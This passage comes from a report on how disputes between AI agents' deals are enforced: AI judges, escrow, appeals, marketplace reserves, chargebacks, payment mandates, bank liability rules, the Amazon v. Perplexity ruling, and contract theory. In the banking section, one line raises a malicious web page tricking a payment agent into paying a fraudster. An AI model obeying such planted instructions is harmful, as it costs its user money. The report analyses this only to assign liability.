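The same judge does much better if it reviews only disputed work. Suppose buyers object to 90% of bad work and, by mistake, to 5% of good work, and both sides post $25. An honest seller then makes about $18.90 per order and a cheating seller about $7. A buyer that deliberately objected to good work would lose about $3 on average. This is a strong argument for releasing the money unless someone objects, but it depends on buyers noticing almost all bad work. Disputed orders are also likely to be harder to judge than average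 ones, so the judge would make more mistakes than it did in testing.

### More judges, smaller tasks and appeals

Kota's results suggest using several AI judges to identify hard cases rather than to settle cases by majority vote. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. People would decide the other 53%. Arnone and Giacalone (2026), in *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution*, propose a similar division of labour for people who have lost cryptocurrency to fraud or failed exchanges. AI tools help the parties organise their evidence, a smart contract holds the money and carries out the result, and humans keep authority over decisions that need interpretation. They haven't tested the design on real disputes.

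Human review of labels could be affordable at $7 a sample, especially if few orders end in a dispute. But reviewing a legal translation or a market report takes an expert, whose fee could easily exceed the price of the work. Tomašev and colleagues worry that careful verification could become a luxury, and that users with less money would have to rely on unchecked work. They also accept that below a certain value, delegating a task with these safeguards costs more than the task is worth.

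They would rather design tasks to be easy to check. The agent that hands out the work would keep splitting it until some available method can verify each piece. The labelling order could become ten batches of 1,000 images at $10 per batch, with the buyer stopping after the first bad one. The buyer then risks only $10 at a time, and the seller needs a much smaller bond. But checking 400 labels in every batch would take ten times as much work as checking 400 once. Checking only 40 per batch gives the error rate to within about fifteen percentage points, which isn't precise enough to reliably tell a good batch from a mediocre one.

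The buyer could avoid most of this cost by mixing in a few hundred images whose correct labels it already knows. Before the work starts, it would register a hash of the answers with the smart contract so it couldn't change them later. After delivery, it would reveal the answers, and the contract could calculate the seller's score without a judge. The seller would have to trust that the buyer's answers were right, or have someone inspect them after the reveal.

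*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) takes this approach to its limit by letting agents earn money only from tasks whose requirements a machine can verify. Baxi calls this restriction deliberate and accepts that it rules out open-ended creative work and exploratory research. It would exclude ClawBank's logo and much of the work people would most like to hire an agent to do. Splitting a task into parts a machine can check doesn't get around this, because a logo can have the right colours, size and file format and still be ugly.

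Appeals are meant for cases where the judge has failed. Liu and colleagues would keep UMA's vote for ordinary disputes but let anyone who thinks the result is wrong post a bond and appeal to a more trusted reviewer. Voters' tokens would stay locked for a period after each vote. If the reviewer found the result wrong, those who had voted for it would lose tokens to compensate the users they had harmed. The system would agree to settle a market by vote only if the tokens at risk were worth at least as much as an attacker could gain. Under these rules, whoever swung the mineral vote would have expected to lose money.

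Voters also need a reason to examine the evidence. In a simulation using past Polymarket and UMA data, if AI did most of the checking, the rewards needed to attract enough voters were below about $20 in 99% of the markets that met this condition. With 20 minutes of human work per voter, the figure was about $480. Either amount would be large for a $100 order, though a small order needs fewer tokens behind it and might need only one voter.

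None of this would have settled what counts as a suit. Liu and colleagues limit their guarantees to questions with a well-defined answer, and recommend clearer wording, named sources and rules for borderline cases. That is good advice, but unclear terms may be hard to spot in advance. When Wen and colleagues gave four models only the rules of a market and asked whether a dispute would follow, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

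Polymarket's records also contain 1,549 official clarifications of the rules. Nechepurenko found that most came after a question was registered with the oracle but before anyone had proposed an answer. A neutral organiser can reasonably clarify the rules at that stage, but a buyer that could "clarify" what counts as a car after seeing the labels could refuse to pay for almost anything.

An appeal also requires the parties to trust whoever hears it. If the final reviewer is corrupt or careless, the bonds posted at earlier stages protect nobody, so the parties need a reviewer who would lose something by ruling badly. Kalshi fills this role itself. Its staff settle markets against sources named in advance, and an internal committee handles the ambiguous ones.

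## Marketplaces, payment networks and banks as enforcers

Marketplaces, card networks and banks can enforce the deals that agents make through them, as Kalshi does when it settles bets on its own market. In some ways nobody is better placed to do it. None of the buyers has much reason to sue the seller who leaves 1,000 images out of each of 5,000 orders, but if all the orders go through one marketplace, its operator can see the pattern. If the files pass through its servers, the operator can count the images without waiting for a complaint. It may also have the messages in which the agents agreed the terms. It often holds the seller's earnings, and it can close the seller's account.

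Such an operator can do all four jobs of enforcement at very little cost per order. It can move money between balances it controls without a court's permission, and it can act on evidence that would be too weak or too expensive to use in a lawsuit.

### Refunds, holds and chargebacks

The simplest tool is a refund. The buyer complains, the marketplace compares the files with the order, and it moves $10 from the seller's balance to the buyer's. This fails if the seller has already withdrawn everything. Marketplaces can prevent that by holding each payment until a few days after delivery, or by keeping a share of the seller's earnings in reserve. A 10% reserve on 5,000 orders of $100 is $50,000, exactly enough to refund every buyer in the example. Unlike a bond, a reserve builds up from sales, so a small seller doesn't have to find the money before its first order. However, honest sellers wait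 longer for their money.

If the buyer paid by card, it can also ask for a chargeback, which reverses the payment through the banks. In outline, it works like this:

1. The buyer tells the bank that issued its card what went wrong, and sends the terms of the order and some examples of bad labels.
2. The bank checks that the complaint is in time and fits one of the grounds in the card network's rules. It often credits the buyer provisionally.
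3. The bank sends the dispute through the network to the seller's bank, which takes the $100 back from the seller and usually charges a fee.
4. The seller gives up or replies with evidence, such as a delivery record.
5. If the two banks still disagree after seeing the evidence, the network decides.

The buyer doesn't need to find the seller, because the seller's bank has agreed to these rules. That bank generally bears the loss if the seller has vanished, so it has reason to check who its customers are. A buyer who paid in a stablecoin has no such bank, although some issuers can freeze their tokens.

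Chargebacks work better for missing files than for poor labels, since a bank employee is no better than a court at deciding whether a van should be labelled a car. They also favour buyers in small disputes. Suppose a buyer falsely claims that 1,000 images worth $10 were missing, and replying takes half an hour of someone's time at $30 an hour. The seller would spend $15 to defend $10, so it gives in even if it is certain to win. Using agents to handle disputes could make replies cheaper, but it would also make false complaints cheaper.

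### Sellers that return under a new name

An operator can also publish ratings, so that buyers avoid bad sellers, or exclude a seller. Exclusion can be a much heavier penalty than a refund. In the bond example from the previous section, honest work on a $100 order costs $80, so a seller that sends worthless files gains an extra $80. A seller that expects 50 more orders at $20 profit each would lose $1,000 if the marketplace expelled it. Even with only a 50% chance of being caught, its expected loss from expulsion is $500, far more than the $80 it gains by cheating.

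But this assumes that the expelled seller stays out. If it can open a new account for $5 and win orders on the same terms, expulsion costs it $5 instead of $1,000. With the same chance of being caught, starting again would have to cost at least $160 to deter it. The marketplace could charge every newcomer that much, or buyers could pay unknown sellers so little that they make no profit on their first eight orders. Either way, honest newcomers bear the cost of deterring dishonest ones. A refundable deposit, which is a form of bond, is fairer.

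AI agents make this old problem worse because they are easy to copy and delete. One company could run a hundred selling agents and a hundred buying agents that give them five-star ratings. A seller could also keep a well-rated account but switch it to a cheaper model, so the rating would reflect the old model's work.

Ratings also depend on what buyers notice, and the employees in Project Deal didn't seem to notice when their agents got worse prices. In the *CoopEval* experiments, reputation was much less effective than enforceable contracts at getting agents to cooperate, even though agents couldn't return under a new name.

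The remedy is to attach the record to the principal instead of the agent. Payment companies have an advantage because they usually verify the business that receives the money. Mastercard, for instance, keeps a shared list of merchants whose banks have dropped them, with their owners' names, and banks check it before accepting a new merchant. A cheat can still recruit someone else to open the account, but that costs much more than starting another copy of a program.

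Reid and colleagues say that organisations still lack some of the infrastructure they need to deal with each other safely, including agent identity standards. Until such standards exist, a seller expelled from one marketplace can probably take its agent to another that is unaware of the expulsion.

### What a signed mandate proves

Before an operator can reverse a payment fairly, it needs to know what the buyer allowed its agent to do. AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, is meant to supply this evidence through documents called mandates, which the user signs. Legal Context Protocol's *AP2* describes three types:

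- A cart mandate is for purchases with a human present. The user signs the exact list of items, and the merchant signs a guarantee covering delivery and refunds.
- An intent mandate is for purchases the agent makes alone. The user signs limits in advance, such as a maximum price, the kinds of merchant allowed and an expiry date.
- A payment mandate carries the authorisation through the payment network.

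The labelling order would need an intent mandate, because nobody at the buying company reads the terms. Suppose the mandate allows the agent to spend up to $100 on 10,000 labelled images by Friday.

| What goes wrong | What the mandate shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent pays $130. | The payment broke the signed limit. | Who should have stopped it |
| The agent picks a careless seller for $95. | The purchase was within the limit. | Whether anyone owes the buyer for a poor choice |
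| The seller sends 9,000 images. | The buyer asked for 10,000. | How many arrived |
| A thief uses the buyer's key. | The key signed the mandate. | Who was using the key |

The careless seller is the most awkward of these cases for a card network, because an agent can make a bad purchase that fits none of the usual grounds for a chargeback. Those grounds are that the cardholder never authorised the payment, that the goods didn't arrive, or that they weren't as described.

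In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) gives the example of a family that asks its agent for a holiday under $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The family authorised the spending, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman argues that existing dispute procedures don't make clear who should bear the loss: the family, the company whose model misread the request, the airline, the platform that ranked the options or the payment company.

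AP2 includes tables that allocate liability for several kinds of failure, such as an agent picking the wrong item. But these tables bind only the companies that have agreed to follow the standard, and a customer's rights still depend on the card network's rules, the bank's terms and the law.

Wagman wants the industry to settle the question in advance, for example by placing the loss on whoever could have prevented it with the least effort or expense. Card companies did something similar when they introduced chip cards. They moved certain counterfeit-fraud losses to whichever party hadn't adopted the new technology, which gave that party a strong reason to upgrade. With AI agents, it may be harder to identify who could have prevented the loss most easily. If the family wrote only "somewhere near the beach", it is not obvious whether the family should have been clearer or the agent should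 have asked.

For now, some companies avoid the problem by keeping a person involved. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, lets its agents pay merchants, but the user must approve every purchase. The wallet's terms leave delivery and returns to the merchants and preserve the usual rights to dispute a card payment. American Express goes further by extending its purchase protection to transactions that AI agents carry out, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*.

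### Banks that leave the loss with the customer

*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that three large American banks, Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, restricted other companies' agents in October 2026. Citi doesn't let these agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its platforms, though customers can still give some outside services read-only access. Bank of America said its limits would stay until it had procedures for deciding who is liable when an AI authorises a payment.

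CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that month that banks had nonetheless detected some agents at work inside customers' accounts. In November several banks addressed losses caused by these agents. Inteligencia (2026), in *AI Agent Liability*, relays a TechCrunch report that Citi now holds customers responsible for what outside AI tools do with their accounts, even if someone hacks the tool or it leaks the password. PNC changed its terms too, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning. The banks reportedly won't reverse payments that an automated assistant started, even mistaken ones.

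Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that, from November 24, the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer. The bank may also block such tools. Citi's *Terms & Conditions*, an online banking agreement that predates the reported change, already treats any instruction given with valid passwords as the customer's own, no matter who entered them. The idea behind the new terms is therefore an existing one, although the explicit warning about hacked AI tools seems to be new.

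In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rules, Regulation E, limit a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers. If a thief steals a customer's password, the customer loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of finding out, and the limit rises if they take longer. The act forbids agreements that waive these rights. Under the regulators' official commentary, a bank can't use a customer's carelessness to increase their share of the loss.

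How much this helps depends on what "unauthorised" means when the customer has given an agent access. Suppose a customer lets an agent into a bank account to pay a $60 electricity bill:

- **The agent pays $600 by mistake.** The customer will probably bear the loss. Under the commentary, someone who gives another person access is liable even if that person exceeds the instructions, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Backbase's *AI in banking*, a software vendor's blog post, compares this to lending a friend a payment card to buy a sandwich and finding that the friend has bought a Tesla. A court could apply the same rule to software, or treat the agent as the customer's own tool, with the same result.
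- **A thief steals the login from the agent's developer and empties the account.** Here the customer has a much better argument, because the customer never gave the thief access. If a court agrees, a term that makes the customer responsible for every hack would conflict with the act.
- **A malicious web page tricks the agent into paying a fraudster.** This is the hardest case. The bank would say that the agent had permission to make payments and made one. The customer would say that the fraudster was really the one who started it.

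On December 7, 2026, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) said regulators were reportedly examining whether banks are unfairly trying to hold customers liable. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that the AI provider should bear the loss when its software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That would put the loss on the company best able to improve the software, but it would also give customers less reason to write careful instructions.

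A consumer's legal protection also depends on the type of payment. For credit cards, federal law lets a consumer dispute a charge if the goods didn't arrive as agreed. For debit cards, it mostly covers unauthorised or incorrect transfers, so a consumer with a complaint about quality has to rely on the card network's chargeback rules.

Regulation E protects only consumers, so it doesn't help the company that ordered the labelled images. If a business and its bank agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure for payments, and the bank follows it in good faith, the business generally bears the loss even when a thief sent the order. In the Citi agreement, the customer confirms that the security is commercially reasonable and accepts responsibility for outsiders who use its passwords. For many deals between companies' agents, the bank's terms may therefore determine who bears the loss.

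### Amazon v. Perplexity

A platform's strongest sanction is to keep an agent out. Amazon tried to do this to the Assistant, an AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after the launch that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text. Perplexity chose not to use one that would have revealed the agent and so allowed Amazon to block it.

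In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. Amazon had a useful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit let the platform in that case revoke another company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a lawsuit. The judge thought the case was close but found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's.

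The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on August 4. The anti-hacking law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and Judge Smith (2026), writing for three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. The court therefore did not decide whether Perplexity had permission.

The court's reasoning depends on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon. When the user gives the Assistant a task, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The statute applies to persons and the Assistant is a tool, so the court concluded that the user is the one who accesses the site. It added that the statute is mainly criminal, so judges must resolve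 real ambiguities against liability, and that Amazon's reading might have turned ordinary shoppers into accomplices.

Amazon argued that the Assistant is nothing like a passive browser, since it navigates on its own and takes directions from Perplexity. This is a fair point, and the court conceded that no precedent fitted the case perfectly. In *Power Ventures*, the court had simply assumed that the company accessed Facebook. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, welcomed the decision and regards it as technically correct because users operate the tool.

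The court did not address other kinds of claim, such as negligence, and left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough on different facts. A court could therefore rule differently on an agent that shops from its developer's data centre, with no browser on the user's machine. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit. The ruling also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service for users.

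Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless". On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision concerned only the injunction, so Amazon's lawsuit can continue in the lower court.

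The decision mostly changes whom the operator can enforce its rules against. Amazon can still ban shopping agents and suspend customers who use them, but it can't easily use anti-hacking law against the developer of an agent like this one. Suspending customers to keep out an agent also loses Amazon sales. If courts applied the same reasoning to banking, it would help the banks, because a payment that a user makes with a tool would be the user's payment. The ruling doesn't require courts to do so, since it interprets only the two computer-access statutes.

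### Operators with a stake in the result

The main objection to operators as enforcers is that they write the rules, judge disputes under them and often have their own money at stake. Quoine, for example, cancelled B2C2's trades even though its own terms didn't allow it. Amazon sued Perplexity in 2025, the same year it launched its own AI agents. Citi reportedly exempts customers who use its own agents from the extra liability, so the same mistake could cost a customer more if a competitor's agent made it.

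Banks also earn money from customers who leave their savings in accounts that pay little interest. An agent could move those savings overnight to one that pays more, and Albu reports that American lenders have raised this prospect with regulators. A rule that keeps outside agents from moving money protects customers from hackers and also helps the bank keep its deposits. It is hard to know how much each motive matters.

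Operators have a good answer to the charge of favouritism. A bank that lets in unknown software may have to deal with the fraud that follows, and it can't see what the customer told the agent to do. Citi knows how its own agents work and can fix them, so treating them differently isn't necessarily favouritism. A marketplace also needs both buyers and sellers, and if it always sides with one group, the other will leave. Courts and regulators can step in when an operator goes too far.

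The threat to leave is weak when the alternatives are poor. A customer who dislikes Citi's terms can move to another bank, but several of the largest banks adopted similar policies within about six weeks. A seller with years of good ratings on one marketplace usually can't take them to another. The operator may also favour whoever brings in more business, such as a company that places thousands of orders a month over a seller that has just joined.

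Card networks have less of a conflict of interest than marketplaces that sell their own goods. A bank argues for each side, and the network that makes the final decision doesn't sell the goods in dispute. A marketplace could copy part of this arrangement by sending appeals to an outside arbitrator. At a minimum, it could apply the same rules to its own agents as to everyone else's. Outside appeals would cost too much for most $100 orders, but they might be worth it for suspensions, which can destroy a business.

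The controls a company can set up by itself depend on where its agents deal. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance. In the first, one organisation controls every agent and can set whatever limits it likes. In the second, several organisations share an environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules, and their conflicting incentives create new kinds of failure. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority, and control depends on public infrastructure that no company can build alone. They want companies to identify the tier before deciding whether to deploy an agent there.

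One approach the paper considers for the open internet is to limit what the agent may do. The labelling company could restrict its agent to approved sellers and to orders of $100 or less. It would miss some bargains but have fewer disputes to judge. The paper's framework is less help against a seller who cheats on purpose, because it leaves out failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules.

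Someone who disputes an operator's decision may have to sue the operator, as B2C2 did. A seller that loses its account over a $100 order may have far more than $100 to recover, but the terms it accepted may let the operator close accounts for any reason. The Citi agreement gives the bank that right over its online service.

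## Terms that did not foresee what happened

Every kind of enforcer works from the terms the agents agreed on, and those terms never cover everything. Suppose the labelling order puts all two-wheelers under "bicycle". Two days later, a regulator announces that software like the buyer's must tell electric scooters from bicycles. The seller can still deliver the labels it promised, but the buyer can no longer use them. If the two companies agree on new labels and a new price, a court will often hold them to the new deal, and a marketplace can update the order. A smart contract may still pay out on the old terms. Some economists see this rigidity as a strength, because a seller can safely spend money preparing for the job if it knows nobody can change the price.

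Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what happens in every situation that may arise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses the economics of such contracts to study how people specify goals for AI systems. It gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The deal looks complete, but the parties probably didn't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

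### Who controls what the contract leaves open

When a contract has a gap, somebody still has to decide what happens. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divided contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. They defined ownership as holding the residual rights. In their simplest example, a publisher hires a printer for a fixed number of copies. If the book sells unexpectedly well and the contract has no term about a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one.

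The printer will usually agree to a second run for the right price. In Grossman and Hart's model, two companies sign a contract, and each then invests in the relationship. Later they bargain over the decisions the contract left open and split the gain equally. This renegotiation costs nothing and always leads to the best use of the press, so the harm happens earlier, when the companies invest.

Let B(a, q) be one manager's benefit, after subtracting the cost of the investment a, when the open decision is q. Let q* be the best decision for the two companies together, and let q₀ be what would happen if talks failed. The manager in effect chooses a to maximise

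½B(a, q*) + ½B(a, q₀).

The best investment for the two companies together would maximise B(a, q*) alone. The manager instead gives half the weight to a breakdown that never happens, so usually invests the wrong amount.

Ownership matters because it determines what happens if talks fail. Suppose a power station next to a coal mine has a boiler that works badly with impure coal, and nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. If the station owns the mine, it can order the miners to dig where the coal has less ash. If the mine owns the station, it can order changes to the boiler. In the model, when one company hardly cares about the decisions the contract leaves open, the other should control them.

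When the terms of a deal between AI agents don't cover what happened, whoever controls the files, the account or the program decides what to do. A marketplace that may close accounts for any reason has kept much of this residual control. If a smart contract has no clause for changes, nobody has residual control over the money inside it.

### Hold-up in numbers

Suppose a buyer wants labels in its own unusual categories. The finished labels would be worth $100 to this buyer and nothing to anyone else, and the seller's agent would first have to spend $60 on the work.

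Without an enforceable price, the agents bargain when the labels are ready. The seller has already spent its $60 by then, so they divide the $100 the labels are worth to the buyer. An even split pays the seller $50, which is $10 less than it spent. A seller that expects this refuses the job, and the two sides lose a joint gain of $40. Using the other side's sunk investment to extract better terms is called hold-up. With an enforced price of $80, the deal goes ahead and each side gains $20.

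Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the buyer's needs change after the seller has spent its $60. The agreed labels would then be worth nothing, but altered labels would be worth $100 and cost $10 more to make.

If nobody can change the terms, the labels are useful only 90% of the time, so the expected gain is 0.9 × $100 − $60 = $30. If both sides can agree to amend them, the buyer always gets labels worth $100. The cost is $60, plus another $10 one time in ten, so the expected gain is $100 − $60 − $1 = $39.

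How the buyer and seller share the extra $90 depends on the old terms, which still apply if talks fail. The seller can deliver the useless labels and collect $80, so it will accept any new price of at least $90. The buyer would pay up to $180, because it would otherwise pay $80 for nothing. Splitting the gain evenly gives a price of $135. The buyer then loses $35 on the deal instead of $80.

The buyer could protect itself at the start by negotiating a right to change the order if it pays the seller's extra cost, as many building contracts allow. It would then pay $90 for the altered labels.

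| Arrangement | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No enforceable price | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $80, unchangeable | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| $80, amendment by consent | $24.50 | $14.50 | $39 |
| $80, buyer may change the order at cost | $20 | $19 | $39 |

The last arrangement requires someone to verify the extra cost, which the seller has every reason to exaggerate.

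The programmer's rules for releasing the money matter as much as the agreed price because they affect how much the seller ends up with. Suppose the $80 is in escrow, the buyer's needs haven't changed, and the program pays the seller only when the buyer signs. If the buyer gets its money back after a deadline, it can threaten not to sign, and an even split again pays the seller $50. If the money stays locked until both sides sign, the buyer would lose both its $80 and the labels by not reaching a deal, so an even split pays the seller $90.

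### Telling an honest change from a hold-up

A court that sees only the old price and the new one can't easily tell why they differ. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) illustrates this with an American case, *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico*. A company hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 for the season plus two cents per salmon. In Alaska, the fishermen refused to work for less than $100 plus the two cents. The company agreed but later disputed the raise. The trial court upheld the raise, and the appeal court threw it out in 1902.

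A century later, the law professor Debora Threedy found evidence on both sides. The fishermen may honestly have believed that the company's nets were inadequate, which would have made the original deal worse than they expected. But the catch that season was exceptionally large.

American courts now mostly ask whether one side used an improper threat, whether it acted in good faith, and whether circumstances changed unexpectedly. Holden and Malani point out that a real change in circumstances isn't enough to justify a new price. Following the legal economist Steven Shavell, they say a court should compare the rise in price with the rise in cost. In the labelling example, the cost rises by $10 and the price by $55, so the seller uses a real change to get a much better deal. A court would need to know the seller's true costs to make this comparison.

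### Whether unforeseen events have to matter

Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts And Renegotiation*, studied parties who can't describe future events well enough for a court to verify later which one occurred. Such parties could agree in advance on rules for revising the terms, but Hart and Moore concluded that the parties' freedom to replace the contract severely limits the rules they can use. If a rule would leave both sides worse off than a new deal, they will make the new deal, and both know this from the start.

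A 1985 version of the paper adds that these limits depend on how the parties can communicate while they revise the contract. In one version of the bargaining, each side can send the other a letter proposing new prices. The court enforces the original price unless one side produces a letter in which the other offered something different. AI agents can sign and time-stamp every offer, so they could probably prove more about a negotiation than people who bargain by phone.

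Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the idea of incomplete contracts more fundamentally in 1999. They argued that people who can't describe future events may still be able to foresee how those events would affect their payoffs. In the labelling example, the buyer can estimate a 10% chance that the agreed labels will become worthless without imagining a rule about scooters. Maskin and Tirole showed that, under certain assumptions, such parties can do as well as if they had described every event in advance. The parties agree at the start on a procedure that gives both sides reason to tell the truth once the event has happened.

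Grossman and Hart had partly anticipated this objection in a footnote. They imagine many possible futures, each requiring a completely different set of actions. A manager can estimate the benefits without listing the actions, but a complete contract would have to specify the actions for every future. Maskin and Tirole answer that the parties can describe the actions later.

Economists have designed several procedures to make people tell the truth. In Maskin's version from 1977, both parties announce what the goods are worth at the same time, and both pay a large fine if their answers differ. Each party therefore does best by giving the answer it expects from the other, whether that answer is true or false.

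John Moore and Rafael Repullo fixed this in 1988 with a longer procedure, which Holden and Malani illustrate with a sale of glass. The procedure could also apply to a sale of labels worth $100 if good and $60 if poor. Both agents can see the labels' quality, but neither can prove it. The price is $80 for good labels and $40 for poor ones.

1. The buyer's agent reports "good" or "poor". If the seller's agent doesn't challenge the report, the buyer pays the matching price.
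2. If the seller's agent challenges a report of "poor", the buyer pays a $50 fine to a third party. The buyer's agent can then still have the labels for $40.
3. If it accepts, the third party gives the $50 to the seller.
4. If it refuses, the seller also pays the third party $50, and the two agents bargain over the labels from scratch.

Bargaining from scratch would split the value of the labels evenly. If the labels are good, accepting leaves the buyer $60 before the fine and bargaining leaves it $50, so it accepts. If they are poor, accepting leaves it $20 and bargaining leaves it $30, so it refuses. The buyer's choice reveals the quality of the labels. A buyer that calls good labels poor ends up with $10 instead of $20, and a seller that challenges an honest report loses $20 instead of collecting $40. If both agents understand this, they tell the truth and neither pays a fine. A program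 could run this procedure without inspecting the labels.

In the same year, Oliver Hart and John Moore replied to Maskin and Tirole that the parties can renegotiate the procedure too. Once a fine is due, both sides would rather share the $50 than send it to a stranger, and if they both expect to do that, the fine no longer deters lying. Hart and Moore showed that in complicated enough settings, parties who can't rule out renegotiation may gain nothing from writing a contract.

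Procedures like this one can also fail when the two sides honestly disagree. Holden and Malani report a theoretical result from 2012 that even slight differences in what the two sides believe the goods are worth can stop such procedures from producing the truth. In a 2017 laboratory experiment, however, small differences in the two sides' information did only a little damage, though the procedures did worse as the differences grew. This matters in practice because two agents built on different models could easily disagree about how many labels are wrong.

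In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), Hart and Moore gave another reason for fixing terms early. They suggested that people judge what they deserve by what the contract allows, and that someone who gets less than they feel entitled to may stick to the letter of the deal but put in less effort. A fixed price leaves less to resent but adapts less well to events. It isn't clear that this applies to AI agents. An agent may not resent a bad price, in which case flexible terms would have less of a drawback for agents than for people. But it learned from human writing and may imitate human resentment, and its principal can still feel cheated.

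### Using a blockchain to stop renegotiation

The 1999 debate depends on whether parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate. Ordinary contracts do this poorly. The parties could set a huge penalty for reopening the deal, but courts often refuse to enforce penalties larger than the harm, and the parties can agree to drop the penalty anyway. Holden and Malani argue that smart contracts could make the commitment binding. Malani advised a blockchain company, and both had consulted for a blockchain startup, although they say neither relationship bears on the argument.

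In an invented example, Apple buys glass from Corning. Apple can spend $5 to raise the value of the glass to it from $32 to $40, and Corning can spend $5 to cut its production cost from $16 to $10. If they bargain after investing and split the gains evenly, Apple recovers only $4 of its $5 and Corning only $3, so neither invests. The deal then produces a gain of $16, instead of the $20 left after investment costs if both had invested.

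The remedy is to set rules for the later bargaining. Apple may make one final offer, and Corning may reject it and demand a default deal. Under that deal, Corning receives $23.33 and has a five-in-six chance of having to supply the glass. Cutting its production cost by $6 then saves Corning $5 on average, exactly what the investment costs, so Corning is just willing to invest. Apple's final offer only has to match what Corning would get from the default deal, so Apple keeps the full $8 from its own investment.

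This fails if Apple can make a second offer or refuse the default deal. A smart contract would therefore penalise Apple for doing either, by moving a large sum from its account to strangers. The money can't go to Corning, because that would distort Corning's incentives. Holden and Malani compare the arrangement to a machine that burns a company's cash if the company breaks its word. They argue that neither the parties nor a court could reverse the payment. If a court ordered Corning to compensate Apple, the program could increase the penalty by the same amount.

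The program would also have to detect private side deals. Holden and Malani suggest giving it access to the companies' messages and accounts, but concede that it would miss in-person conversations. Monitoring is easier with AI agents, which negotiate through software, although their principals could still phone each other. The penalty also works only if the companies have enough money to pay it. If Apple sends a draft by accident, the program will treat it as the final offer.

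Holden and Malani recommend that parties who know too little to design a procedure like Apple's lock the terms only if they expect hold-up to cost more than inflexibility. In the labelling example, the choice depends on whether a program can verify the work.

If the seller can hold the buyer to the agreed price, it doesn't need unchangeable terms. The $80 is in escrow and the seller collects it by delivering, so the seller can refuse any request for a lower price. Allowing amendment by consent then yields $39, compared with $30 under locked terms. Even if the buyer has some chance of escaping the agreed price, so that the two bargain from scratch, the seller still expects to profit as long as that chance is below 70%.

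Locking the price is much more useful when only the buyer can judge the labels. Suppose the buyer can inspect the labels but can't use them until it signs, and it gets its $80 back if it doesn't sign. If the price can change, the buyer threatens not to sign, and the seller expects $50 and refuses the job. With a locked price, the buyer gains nothing from the threat. It signs for good labels, which are worth $100 and cost $80, and rejects worthless ones, so the deal works without a judge. If the buyer's needs change, it rejects the labels and the seller loses its $60. The total expected gain is therefore $30, with $12 for the seller and $18 for the buyer, which is less than $39 but much better than no deal.

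The advantage disappears if needs change too often. At a fixed price of $80, the seller would refuse once the chance of a change rose above 25%. Above 40%, no fixed price would make the locked deal worthwhile for both sides.

### The cost of inflexibility

*Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (Sklaroff, 2017) argues that businesses rely on being able to adjust their deals. Vague language provides some of that flexibility. A company that hires a sales agent can't list everything the agent should do, so it asks for "commercially reasonable efforts" and leaves a court to decide later what that meant. Computer code has no equivalent, because a program needs a definite condition to check.

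The other source of flexibility is the freedom not to enforce a term. Suppose a supplier sends a customer poor goods and wants to compensate by allowing 60 extra days to pay. Under an ordinary contract, the two can settle this in a phone call. Sklaroff argues that a smart contract allows only the changes they prepared for at the start, and that any other change requires a new contract. Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, similarly objects that smart contracts rest on a narrow view of what law does. People sometimes write terms they know no court would enforce, or choose not to enforce terms that a court would.

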